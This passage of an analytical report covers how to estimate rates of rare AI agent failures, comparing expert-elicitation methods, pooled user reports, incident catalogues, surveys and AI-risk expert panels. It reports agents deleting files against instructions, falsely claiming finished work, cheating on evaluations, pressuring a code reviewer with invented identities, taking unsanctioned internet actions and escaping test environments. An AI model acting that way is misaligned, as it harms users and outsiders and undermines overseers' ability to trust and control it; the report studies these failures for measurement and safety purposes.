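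### Results from past panels

Cooke and Goossens collected the results of 45 panels, in which 521 experts made over 67,000 judgements on subjects from crane accidents and volcanoes to option trading. They compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally and with using only the best-scoring expert. Performance weights had the highest combined score (calibration times information) in 27 panels. In another 15, they put all the weight on the best expert, so the two methods gave the same answer. The best expert alone did better in two panels, and equal weights in one.

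Weighting experts equally usually gave a reasonable but rather vague answer, and occasionally a bad one. When eight experts estimated how radioactive material settles on surfaces in dry conditions, the equally weighted answer had a calibration score of 0.001 on 14 seed questions. The best expert, who received all the weight under the classical model, scored 0.52. But a panel may not include a good expert. Four experts on the movement of radioactive material through soil did so badly that no choice of weights produced a good result.

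Poor calibration was also common in 33 professional studies carried out after 2006. Of their 320 experts, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In 25 of the 33 studies, at least one expert had acceptable calibration, but the organisers would have had trouble identifying such experts without seed questions.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out a weakness in the comparison of the 45 panels. Cooke and Goossens judged the methods by the same score that determines the performance weights, and on the same seed questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 later studies. Their comparison has the same weakness. Testing the methods on the real questions would be ideal, but the answers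 rarely become known, so researchers use cross-validation instead. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the combined answer on the rest.

*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives results for two studies using every possible roughly even split of the seed questions.

| Study | Weights | Calibration | Information | Combined score |
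|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seed questions | Performance | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 15 seed questions | Equal | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Vesuvius, 16 seed questions | Performance | 0.28 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Vesuvius, 16 seed questions | Equal | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

In both studies, performance weights gave a more informative but less well calibrated answer than equal weights. Across all the later studies, performance weights still had the higher combined score in cross-validation, and their lead grew as more questions were used to set the weights. But the combined score lets narrower ranges compensate for worse calibration, so someone more worried about false confidence than about vague answers, as a safety regulator might be, could reasonably prefer equal weights.

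### The dispute over equal weights

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Cooke has objected to work by two of the research teams. He found large differences between the scores that Lin and Cheng published in 2008 and those in his database, and couldn't identify six of their 28 panels. He also found errors in the computer program that Flandoli and colleagues used.

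However, correcting the program did not clearly help Cooke's case. In the Vesuvius study, Flandoli and colleagues found that performance weights scored slightly higher than equal weights, 0.377 to 0.365. With the program that Cooke considers reliable, equal weights scored higher, 0.380 to 0.231. One study is weak evidence, but it suggests that the errors were not simply biased against his method. Cooke is also not neutral, since he invented the classical model, and its users have produced nearly all the validation data.

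Performance weights can also make the final answer depend on very few people. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions whose answers were correlated. The optimised weights were so concentrated that the panel effectively had only 1.2 to 1.5 members. Correcting the calibration score for the correlation did not improve the combined answers to new questions. This concentration is a drawback for rare behaviours because the method may give no weight to the one person who has seen the behaviour.

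Letting experts weight themselves is probably worse than either method. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that the most overconfident people may claim the most weight, and that women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men rate theirs. If the organisers have ten or more relevant seed questions, it seems worth scoring the experts even if everyone then receives equal weight, because the scores can show when the whole panel is badly wrong.

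Analysts must also choose whether to average the experts' distributions or the ends of their ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the ends gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging their distributions would keep both possibilities. Cooke applied a method equivalent to averaging the ends to the 33 later studies. In 18 of those studies, the results were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject them. IDEA studies commonly average the ends, although the discussion between rounds should reduce the most extreme disagreements before the averaging.

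### Tests of the IDEA protocol

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people, divided at random into eight groups, to predict 14 quantities such as water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. One was the starfish estimate described earlier. They could eventually check the answers to 13 of the questions.

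Before discussion, the participants' 80% ranges typically contained the true value 69% of the time. After discussion, the groups' ranges contained it 77% of the time, close to the ideal 80%. Six of the eight groups also gave best estimates that were more accurate than those of three-quarters of the individuals. Combining the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds gave no improvement over an average group of five to nine.

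The discussion made a modest difference. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. But when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people to think again.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate. Women's ranges contained the true value 81% of the time and men's 61%, partly because women gave wider ranges. When asked to nominate experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women. An organiser who relied on reputation would therefore have recruited more men than women, even though the men were less well calibrated.

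Researchers have also used IDEA to predict which scientific findings will replicate, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the predictions were accurate. Both applications are encouraging, but neither involved extremely small probabilities.

### Overconfidence, anchoring and availability

The reef study measured overconfidence directly, since ranges that should have contained 80% of the true values contained only 69%. The classical model's calibration score is less specific, because an expert can score badly by giving ranges that are too narrow, ranges that are far too wide, or estimates that are consistently too high or low.

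Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have already seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants before asking what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People can also anchor on their own first answers. In the reef study, participants typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates after the discussion.

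Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the public how many Americans died a year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. The experiment also showed anchoring. Participants who were first told that about 50,000 people a year died in motor accidents tended to give higher estimates for the other causes than those told that about 1,000 died from electrocution.

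These participants were not specialists, and an engineer who works with incident data every day may do better. But the same biases could easily affect a panel on AI agents. A widely reported accident like the database deletion at PocketOS is easy to remember, while panel members may not remember an agent's false claim to have checked its work.

Evidence supports some remedies. IDEA's question format, described earlier, reduced overconfidence in one experiment. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which many biases disappeared after changes to how questions were worded and how information was presented. Their own study supports averaging several people's estimates and, less strongly, having people discuss them.

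### The US nuclear regulator's pipe-break estimates

The closest engineering precedent for estimating rare AI failures comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nuclear plants must have emergency cooling systems that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The NRC wanted to know whether a smaller break would be a more sensible basis for the rules. Large breaks had never happened, and models of how pipes crack were not adequate on their own, so it used expert elicitation. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) reports the results.

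The panel had twelve members, from reactor companies, consultancies, US national laboratories, and nuclear safety organisations in Sweden and Germany. With the panel's help, NRC staff divided the question of how often a large pipe breaks by reactor type, pipe system, material, and how the metal deteriorates. Several panellists then calculated failure frequencies for a few precisely defined "base cases".

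Each expert compared other parts of the system with a base case, for example by judging that a certain kind of pipe was three times as likely to fail. In day-long individual interviews, they gave a middle value, a 90% range and their reasons for each ratio. The staff combined each expert's ratios into total accident frequencies, then showed everyone the preliminary results and let them revise their answers. This approach deliberately anchored the estimates to the base case. A well-measured base case is a better starting point than a guess, but an error in it could affect several experts' estimates at once.

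The experts broadly agreed about what causes pipes to fail, but not about how often they fail. For some of the rarer accidents, the 95% confidence bounds on the group estimate differed by a factor of a thousand, about the same gap as between managers' and engineers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. The table gives the group's estimates for pressurised water reactors, one of the two types studied, as accidents per plant per year. The percentiles show the uncertainty a typical panellist expressed.

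| Leak, in gallons per minute | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| Over 5,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Over 500,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The 95th percentile is about 33 times the 5th for the smallest leaks and about 2,300 times the 5th for the largest. For the largest leaks, the mean is 24 times the median because a small chance of a much higher rate dominates the average.

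Only the smallest leaks had happened often enough for the panel's estimates to be compared with experience. For boiling water reactors, the mean estimate was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, against an observed rate of 5.5 in 10,000. For pressurised water reactors, the estimate was twice the observed rate, mainly because the experts expected a particular kind of corrosion to cause more failures. These results are reassuring, but they aren't an independent test, since many panellists had started from the same operating data.

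The NRC also allowed for overconfidence by widening the estimates of experts whose ranges were unusually narrow. Widening every expert's range could have raised the estimated frequencies by more than the report considered supportable.

The method of combining the experts' estimates affected the results more than any other choice the analysts tested. They used the geometric mean for their main results because it was close to the panel's median. The arithmetic mean and the average of the experts' full distributions both gave significantly higher figures for the mean and the 95th percentile. The report therefore did not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose, and the NRC's staff also considered the alternatives when they chose break sizes for a proposed rule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had already reviewed a draft of the study in December 2004 and recommended changes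 before the NRC asked for public comments.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

To see why the method matters, suppose five experts estimate an agent's failure rate as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by five:

(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001 + 0.0000001)/5 ≈ 0.000222, or about 1 in 4,500.

The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which is the same as averaging the exponents:

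10^(−(3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7)/5) = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The arithmetic mean is about 22 times the geometric mean. For a service that handles a million tasks a day, the arithmetic mean gives 222 expected failures a day and the geometric mean gives 10.

The highest estimate accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. If the first expert had said 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean would have risen about ninefold and the geometric mean by only 58%. But the geometric mean is more sensitive to estimates that are too low. If the last expert had said 1 in 10 billion, the geometric mean would have fallen by three-quarters and the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed.

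The appropriate mean depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the arithmetic mean is the chance that the next task fails. If all five are making rough estimates of the same rate, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better estimate of that rate. The organisers seldom know which case applies, so they have another reason to publish the individual estimates.

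Test results can settle part of the disagreement. Suppose the organisers treat the five estimates as equally likely to be right, and the agent then completes 10,000 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of that result, which all but rules out the highest estimate. Bayes' rule reduces the expected failure rate from 22 in 100,000 to about 1.4 in 100,000. The tests barely distinguish the two lowest estimates, but the difference between them matters less because both rates are so low.

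Organisers may also want their result to represent expert opinion in general. Cooke and Goossens quote guidance on earthquake risk, written for the NRC, which suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might then deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. If the organisers gave that weight to the expert who said 1 in 1,000 and divided the rest equally among the others, the arithmetic mean would fall to about 1 in 27,000. That figure may fairly describe what experts believe, but it is not necessarily a good estimate of the risk.

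The result depends so much on the method that anyone who chooses the method after seeing the estimates can largely determine the result. Cooke and Goossens recommend that everyone involved agree on the method in advance.

### From seed questions to very small risks

Cooke and Goossens leave open how far good scores on seed questions predict good answers to the real ones, even for ordinary quantities. Their one example where the real answers later became known is a study of office rents, and its real questions closely resembled the seed questions. Questions about rare AI failures are less similar to any that the organisers can score.

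The calibration score checks only an expert's median and the two ends of their 90% range. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside that range. This gives very little evidence about how well the expert judges a 5% chance, and almost none about how well they judge a chance of one in a million.

If people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, as the study of causes of death suggests, a correction based on common events could make their estimates of rare events worse. Experts may have less of this bias, but the organisers can't assume that a person's errors stay the same as the probabilities get smaller.

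Seed questions about rates that are small but measurable would be a better test. A developer with ten million logged sessions could look for harmless oddities that happen about once in 100,000 sessions, such as an agent switching languages for no reason. The logs would contain about 100 examples of each, enough to measure its rate to within about 20%. Experts who had not seen the logs could then estimate these rates, and the organisers could check whether their ranges contained the measured rates.

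An expert who did well would have shown some ability to judge rates of 1 in 100,000, which ordinary seed questions can't establish. This would still be weaker evidence that they can judge rates of dangerous behaviour, particularly deception, which is much harder to spot in the logs. For anything too rare to appear in the logs, the organisers would again have to extrapolate.

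## Reports from users and records of incidents

People who supervise AI agents at work can report what they have seen without being good at judging small probabilities. A large group of them may have watched more tasks than a developer could feasibly test. The main difficulty is working out how many failures they missed, forgot or kept quiet about.

### Pooling what users have seen

If someone runs 2,000 agent tasks and never sees the agent delete data without permission, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is 1.5 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which is too high to be very reassuring. But if 500 people each run 2,000 tasks and none of them reports a deletion, the total is a million tasks and the bound falls to about 3 in a million.

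That figure assumes that the users noticed and reported every deletion. If N is the total number of tasks and r is the share of deletions that users notice and report, the bound becomes

3/(r × N).

The bound rises to 3 in 100,000 when users report only one deletion in ten. To see why, suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, so that the 500 users have had about ten deletions. The chance of hearing of none would be about 1 in 22,000 if users reported every deletion, but 37% if each deletion had a one-in-ten chance of being reported.

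An analyst could also use the pooled reports in conservative Bayesian inference. If one in ten incidents gets reported, a million tasks with no reported incidents would count as about 100,000 clean tasks.

The share of incidents that users report, r, is hard to estimate because a lack of reports could mean that deletions are rare or that users seldom report them. One approach is to audit a more common failure. If reviewers read 5,000 sessions and find 90 cases of severe overselling, nine of which users had reported, then r for overselling is one in ten. It could be much higher for deletions, which are hard to overlook, and much lower for well-hidden deception.

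False reports can also outnumber real ones. In a pool of a million tasks, a true deletion rate of 1 in a million would produce only about one real report. If users wrongly report a deletion in 1 of 100,000 harmless tasks, the same pool would produce about ten false ones. Someone therefore has to check each report against the logs, although with so few reports this should not take long.

The 500 users should also work at different organisations. If they all use the same agent with the same permissions at one company, their million tasks provide rather little evidence about users elsewhere, though they provide a lot about that company.

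### Reports that users post online

Users post some of this testimony online without being surveyed. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. All of them mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

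To check the scoring, two human reviewers scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77. However, 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

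Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report their own reactions to medicines. Individual reports may be inaccurate, but together they can alert researchers to a problem. The posts seem good enough for that purpose. They describe agents deleting files against instructions and claiming to have done work they hadn't, all apparently in ordinary use.

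These reports are much weaker evidence about how often scheming happens. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more general discussion of scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. But if people ran five times as many agent tasks in the last month as in the first, the rate per task would not have risen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that heavier use of agents, or more attention to good evidence, could account for the trend.

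### METR's catalogue

METR's catalogue is smaller and more selective. METR began collecting incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The June 2026 copy of *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability evaluations and 24 in public documents, and participating companies shared the other two anonymously. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same total later that summer.

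METR graded each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed the incidents within each tier according to how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same overreach or discover the deception.

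Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, which is one reason to take METR's warning about worse incidents seriously.

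The mix of sources also depends on which companies publish incidents. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that publish no incidents are missing from the count, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR's own 18 incidents were the ones its staff found most interesting among more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

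### Why a catalogue gives no rate

The 44 incidents would imply a rate of 1 in 1,000 if they came from 44,000 tasks, and 1 in a million if they came from 44 million. The catalogue does not include the number of tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate, and adding more incidents would not change that.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of AI agent failures, attacks and weaknesses that became public between 2022 and 2026. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, or 38%. This figure depends almost entirely on how the events came to light, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent failure does harm.

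| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that researchers disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers had disclosed twice as many weaknesses, with harm equally uncommon among them, the overall share of records involving harm would have fallen from 38% to 27%, even if agents behaved the same way. The share also depends on who publishes the records. Harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, but this rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

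For the same reason, the registry's figures on autonomy don't show that requiring approval prevents harm, though it may well do so. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that ask for approval. But the second group includes only two records from real-world attacks or accidents, and the rest are mostly weaknesses and demonstrations.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built from news stories miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It guesses that under-reporting is by far the larger effect. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out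 in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes rely mostly on public information, so they leave out private records, such as an agent's reasoning, that might explain what went wrong.

The number of incidents depends on what one counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event, but only within a four-day window. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that later articles can therefore make one incident look like several. Conversely, a single entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, covers 31,088 passwords and other secrets that researchers found in public code repositories, where users of a coding agent had published their settings files. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that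 the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but it's hard to say what that number measures.

Researchers can try to estimate the missing exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by a proxy for how much AI is used in the relevant field, and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from changes in attention. This approach seems more promising for measuring trends than absolute rates. If the database always captures one incident in 50, the calculated rate is 50 times too low, but a doubling of that rate still reflects a real doubling.

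NASA runs a voluntary scheme for reporting aviation safety problems, and Kumar and colleagues cite its warning that the reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Such reports can still reveal hazards that nobody was testing for, both in aviation and in AI agents. InjecAgent, a common set of 1,054 security tests for agents, consists entirely of cases in which an attacker triggers the failure, while the registry has 92 failures with no attacker. An expert panel that took its questions only from tests like InjecAgent would never be asked about an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative.

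### The UK institute's 122 runs

When the number of test runs is known, the rate of a behaviour can be calculated, although that rate may apply only to the conditions of the test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Incident Report*, a rare account of dangerous behaviour that gives the total number of runs. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

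| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

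AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within its scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The public cannot buy these models in the configurations that AISI tested.

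The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind. Treating Mythos 5's nine runs as independent would give a 95% range of about 11% to 35% for its rate under these conditions, but the real uncertainty is larger. The other five models had no failures, but 44 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

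AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. If agents in ordinary office use did something similar in one task in a million, Mythos 5's rate in this exercise would be about 200,000 times as high. An expert asked how often agents deceive strangers could therefore defend either rate, depending on the conditions they had in mind.

Much smaller differences in conditions can also matter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of public sessions but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation behind the study. Both sets were real coding work, assessed by the same kind of automated judge. A user from the public group could honestly describe overselling as a regular nuisance even though a user at Transluce might never have seen it.

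### The incidents of summer 2026

AISI detected its agents' behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and published its account in August. Other incidents took longer to become public. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments as early as April. Anthropic disclosed this only on 30 July, according to the news agency Anadolu, so a list of public incidents compiled at the end of June could not have included these break-ins.

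The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, came to light much faster. It took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had spotted the intruder itself, which probably explains the short delay. When an agent's actions have no victim, or the victim notices nothing, the public depends on the developer to find and disclose the incident.

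These delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. Analysts can partly correct for this. If half of all incidents have historically come to light within a month, they can double the count for the latest month. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a more careful version of this correction, but even that version can only account for incidents that eventually become public.

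Some evidence suggests that many do not. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, published by Capitol Releases, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee as telling Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. This third-hand remark includes no number, so it can't be used to calculate r, but it suggests that r for incidents inside developers was well below one.

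### Surveys of technology staff

Industry surveys often ask managers or security staff whether an AI agent has caused trouble at their firm. A typical headline might be that 60% of firms had an agent act outside its instructions in the past year. This hypothetical figure is a share of firms, so it could be high even if agents rarely acted this way. Converting it into a rate per task requires the number of tasks.

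If each firm ran n tasks with the same independent failure rate p, the share of firms with at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a share of 60%, p is about 0.92/n. The same 60% is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 9 in 10,000 if each firm ran 1,000 tasks, or about 9 in 10 million if each ran a million.

The share can also rise while agents improve. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. If the firm expands to a million tasks a year and the failure rate halves, the chance rises to more than 99%. Repeating the survey question each year would then make the problem appear to be getting worse.

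The definition of a failure matters just as much. "Acted outside its instructions" might cover both an agent that put a file in the wrong folder and one that wiped a customer database. If the survey combines them, the dangerous cases could be 1% of the total or 50%, and readers can't tell which. Answers also depend on how closely firms look for failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so the most careful firms in a survey could appear to have the worst agents.

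Survey results can also depend on who answered. A survey company may recruit respondents from an online panel, a sponsor's customer list or the audience of a security conference, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more likely to take part. Senior managers might know about a deletion that stopped the business for a day but not about the dozens that an engineer quietly reversed. If several people from the same firm respond, the survey may count one accident several times.

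The sponsor may also have a stake in the answer. A company that sells security tools for agents benefits from a high figure, while one that sells the agents benefits from a low one. Either can shift the figure without falsifying anything, by defining failure broadly or narrowly. A sponsored survey is easier to trust when its report includes the full questionnaire, how participants were recruited and how many people declined to answer.

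Such surveys would be much more useful if organisers asked the people who run the agents how many tasks the agents had run in the past month, what permissions they had, and how many times they had deleted something without authorisation. Organisers could also ask how respondents would have found out about such a deletion, and take the counts from logs where possible. They could then pool the answers for similar agents and permissions, and use an audit to estimate how many failures respondents had missed.

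## Expert panels on AI risk

Most expert panels estimate how likely AI is to cause serious harm in the coming years or decades, whereas user surveys can only count past failures. For 2030 alone, the panels' estimates range from less than one in a thousand to more than one in five. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of serious harm, although the choice of experts and the method of averaging also matter.

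### The MIT and University of Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, government policymakers, staff at the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from financial firms and other large companies. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and one another's anonymous reasons.

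The researchers asked about 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for a future in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

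A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
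| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, from a system's own goals or from an accident. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, bringing the number of risks that did so to five.

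Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these probabilities together as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask for that probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same few disasters counted under several headings, the chance could be little more than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The headings do overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

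The percentages are also arithmetic means, which a few very high answers can raise, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The order of the risks is also uncertain. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap heavily. These intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts might be.

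If the experts on a panel are similar, they might all be too worried. Some panel members nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The experts also rated only their own fields, which may have added to this bias, because people often choose a field they think is important.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

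The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports much lower probabilities, but for a much worse disaster. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Participants answered separately for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

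| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities by 2030 is about 20 times the estimate for rapid progress and 270 times the one for slow progress. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The rapid-progress and slow-progress estimates use a threshold of 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people and about 800 times the MIT study's threshold for deaths. They also exclude financial losses of any size. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

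But the definitions don't explain everything. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying these gives roughly 16% by 2031.

The MIT panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. A cyberattack that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion would also meet the institute's lower threshold, as would many smaller accidents unrelated to weapons, so the institute's figure should be higher than the MIT panel's, but it is lower. The MIT study also counted intangible harm, which may explain some of the difference, and its means give more influence to the most worried experts than the institute's medians do. It is also quite possible that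 the MIT panel was more pessimistic.

Replacing the experts with superforecasters might not lower the estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. But for the smaller disaster, the median superforecaster said 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

Comparing the estimates for slow and rapid progress may be more useful than looking at either set alone. The median estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. This ratio depends less on who took part, because generally pessimistic people will tend to give high answers for both scenarios.

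### Following one estimate through a panel

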